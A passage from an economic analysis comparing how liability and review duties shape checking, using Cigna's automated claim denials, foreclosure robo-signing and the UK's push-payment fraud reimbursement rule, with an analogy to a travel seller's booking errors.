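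At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 15,000 hours at three minutes each. ProPublica also reported that the doctors could reject a claim without opening the patient's file. Cigna called the report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how and when the company uses PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

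The case is still undecided. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that batch denials bypass the individual physician review that the law requires. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that three patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. A patient who doesn't know who or what reviewed her claim can therefore have trouble challenging a poor review.

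By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify the case as a class action and 11 January 2027 for Cigna to respond. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

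Cigna's incentives differ from the travel seller's because an insurer that wrongly denies a $300 claim keeps $300 it should have paid. The first claim in the patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) is for benefits under federal law, which mostly lets a patient recover what the plan owed her. The insurer keeps the money unless she sues, and if she wins, it pays roughly the $300 it already owed, plus legal costs and perhaps her lawyer's fees. An insurer that considered only these amounts would have little reason to pay a doctor to find wrongful denials. This doesn't prove that Cigna reasoned this way, and many of the denials may have been correct.

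### Foreclosure affidavits

American mortgage companies faced a similar duty. In many states, a lender needs a court's approval to foreclose on a home and supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the debt. In 2010 it became widely known that some employees were signing affidavits without knowing whether they were true, which newspapers called robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute. He said he knew little of what his affidavits contained beyond the borrower's name and the figures.

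Courts had generally accepted the signatures, so a careful review gave the lender little more legal protection than a quick one. Borrowers' lawyers exposed the problem by questioning the signers under oath. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states over this and other practices, in a deal worth about $25 billion. The threat of such a penalty could have made careful review worthwhile, but few companies seem to have expected one.

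Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, but that a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. If errors about the debt were rare, reading every file might have prevented few wrongful foreclosures. But the affidavits filed in court also stated that someone had checked, which was false even when the debt was real.

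### A duty to review without liability for the loss

The travel example separates the effect of a duty to review from the effect of liability. Suppose a law requires an employee to approve every booking, but regulators can't see how carefully the employee checks it. The table shows the seller's cheapest choice at a 1% error rate and its expected cost per booking.

| What the seller owes for an error | No duty to review | Duty to approve each booking |
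|---|---|---|
| Its $30 fee | No review, $0.30 | Quick click, $0.54 |
| The whole $400 loss | Full check, $3.10 | Full check, $3.10 |

If the seller owes only its fee, a duty to review leads to nominal review. If it owes the whole loss, the duty changes nothing when review is worthwhile, because the seller already does the full check. But if its agent is too accurate for any review to be worthwhile, the duty causes waste by requiring the seller to click through a review anyway.

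The Cigna and foreclosure cases fit the top right cell, but they are weak tests of the theory because they became famous for how poor the reviews looked. Other companies with the same duties may have reviewed their cases properly without attracting attention.

### British banks and payment fraud

The UK has tried nearly the opposite policy. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into approving a payment themselves. A bank must repay even if it checked the payment carefully. The customer's bank normally repays her within five business days, and the bank that received the money bears half the cost.

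The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the customer's bank may deduct up to £100. The bank can refuse a claim if the customer wasn't cautious enough, for instance by ignoring a warning, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule excludes international payments and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost to scams that qualified, or £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026).

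Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023. The value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million that customers sent.

Banks also checked payments more. Frontier Economics classified what 23 firms said they had done since 2023. Eight had introduced holds or pauses for payments that looked risky, and about 12 had increased their contact with customers. Some employed specialist teams to talk to customers during a suspected scam, which they called "breaking the spell". One firm had expected its losses under the rule to rise to £15–20 million a year. Its chief executive led a review that produced new fraud-detection software and a system for holding suspicious payments, and its losses were about half the forecast.

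In the same month that the duty to repay victims took effect, the law also made it easier for banks to delay payments. According to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, a bank can hold a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The timing makes it hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

The duty to repay applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, but it changed some firms' incentives more than others'. Members of an earlier voluntary code had already repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most other firms had repaid 17%. Six of the 12 firms outside the code reported new or changed payment delays, compared with two of the 11 inside it. This difference fits the theory, but with so few firms it could be due to chance. Frontier Economics also quotes firms outside the code that named the cost of repaying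 victims as a main reason for their investment.

Frontier Economics gives more weight to which firms saw fraud fall. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by at most 23%. Firms with high fraud rates had the most to lose under the new rule. But they also had the most room to improve, and unusually high rates often fall on their own.

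The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2026), objects that this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts fraud when the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when the customer sends the money. Many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned older scams, since victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it. UK Finance also includes business and international payments. Frontier Economics' method suits the question better, but it counts only scams reported within six months, so it can't show whether scams reported later also fell.

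Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Fraud fell by £73 million, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million. But losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that increase, and if scams that take longer to emerge fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the rule was probably still worthwhile because fraud would otherwise have grown.

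### Selective checks and customers' approvals

The British figures show why banks don't have employees approve every payment. At the old fraud rate of £181 per £1 million, the expected loss on a £500 payment was about £0.09, far less than the cost of a phone call. If software can flag a group of payments in which one in ten is fraudulent, the expected loss on each £500 payment rises to £50, far more than a call costs. A travel seller's error rate is much higher, but it can also save money by having people check the risky bookings.

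Making banks pay didn't seem to make customers careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, although some banks said this exception was hard to use. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so most had little reason to change their behaviour. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims for lack of caution while others rejected none, which suggests firms disagree about what a careful customer would do. Courts could also find it hard to decide whether travellers who click "confirm" were careful enough.

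Banks also show warnings both to prevent scams and to support refusing a claim. One stakeholder gave Frontier Economics examples of payments through other companies' apps that took the customer through six to 16 screens. Banks reject few claims for lack of caution, so these warnings probably have little legal value. They would have much more if a warning were a complete defence.

The evaluation couldn't determine whether banks now delay too many honest payments, because firms didn't provide comparable figures for how often they held payments or how often they did so wrongly. A travel seller would need similar figures to judge its own checks.

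### Who bore the loss, and whether review was a defence

Medicine, insurance, lending and payments differ in who pays for a mistake, how a review helps the defendant, and how easily others can judge the review.

| Case | Did the party responsible for the review bear the whole loss? | Was review a defence? | Could others judge its quality? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American malpractice | No, insurance usually paid damages | Yes, if the care was reasonable | Partly, from medical records and expert evidence | More tests, with no measurable benefit |
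| Cigna's denials | No, patients bore much of it | The law required it, and courts haven't decided whether these reviews were enough | Mainly from internal records | Reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial |
| Foreclosure affidavits | No, homeowners bore much of it | In practice, a signature was usually enough | Only after lawyers questioned the signers | Employees signed without checking |
| British payment fraud | Most of it, shared between two banks | No | Courts didn't need to judge it | More software, calls and payment holds, and less fraud |

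The comparison suggests that making a business pay for losses leads to better checking than requiring it to review each case. But the cases differ in many other ways, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of the three factors. Banks, for instance, already had large fraud departments and data on millions of payments. Each bank also usually paid only half of a reimbursable claim, yet many still invested in prevention, perhaps because software costs little per payment when it covers so many.

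The malpractice evidence also shows that more checking isn't always better. Malpractice is the only case in which someone else paid for most of the extra checks, and the only one in which researchers looked for a benefit from them and found none.

Package sellers in the EU and the UK are in a similar position to the British banks, and so are American travel agencies for the errors that airlines bill to them through debit memos. An American seller whose contract limits its liability to a $30 fee is in a position more like Cigna's. If a new law required only that an employee of that seller approve each booking, the employee would probably click to approve bookings without checking them.
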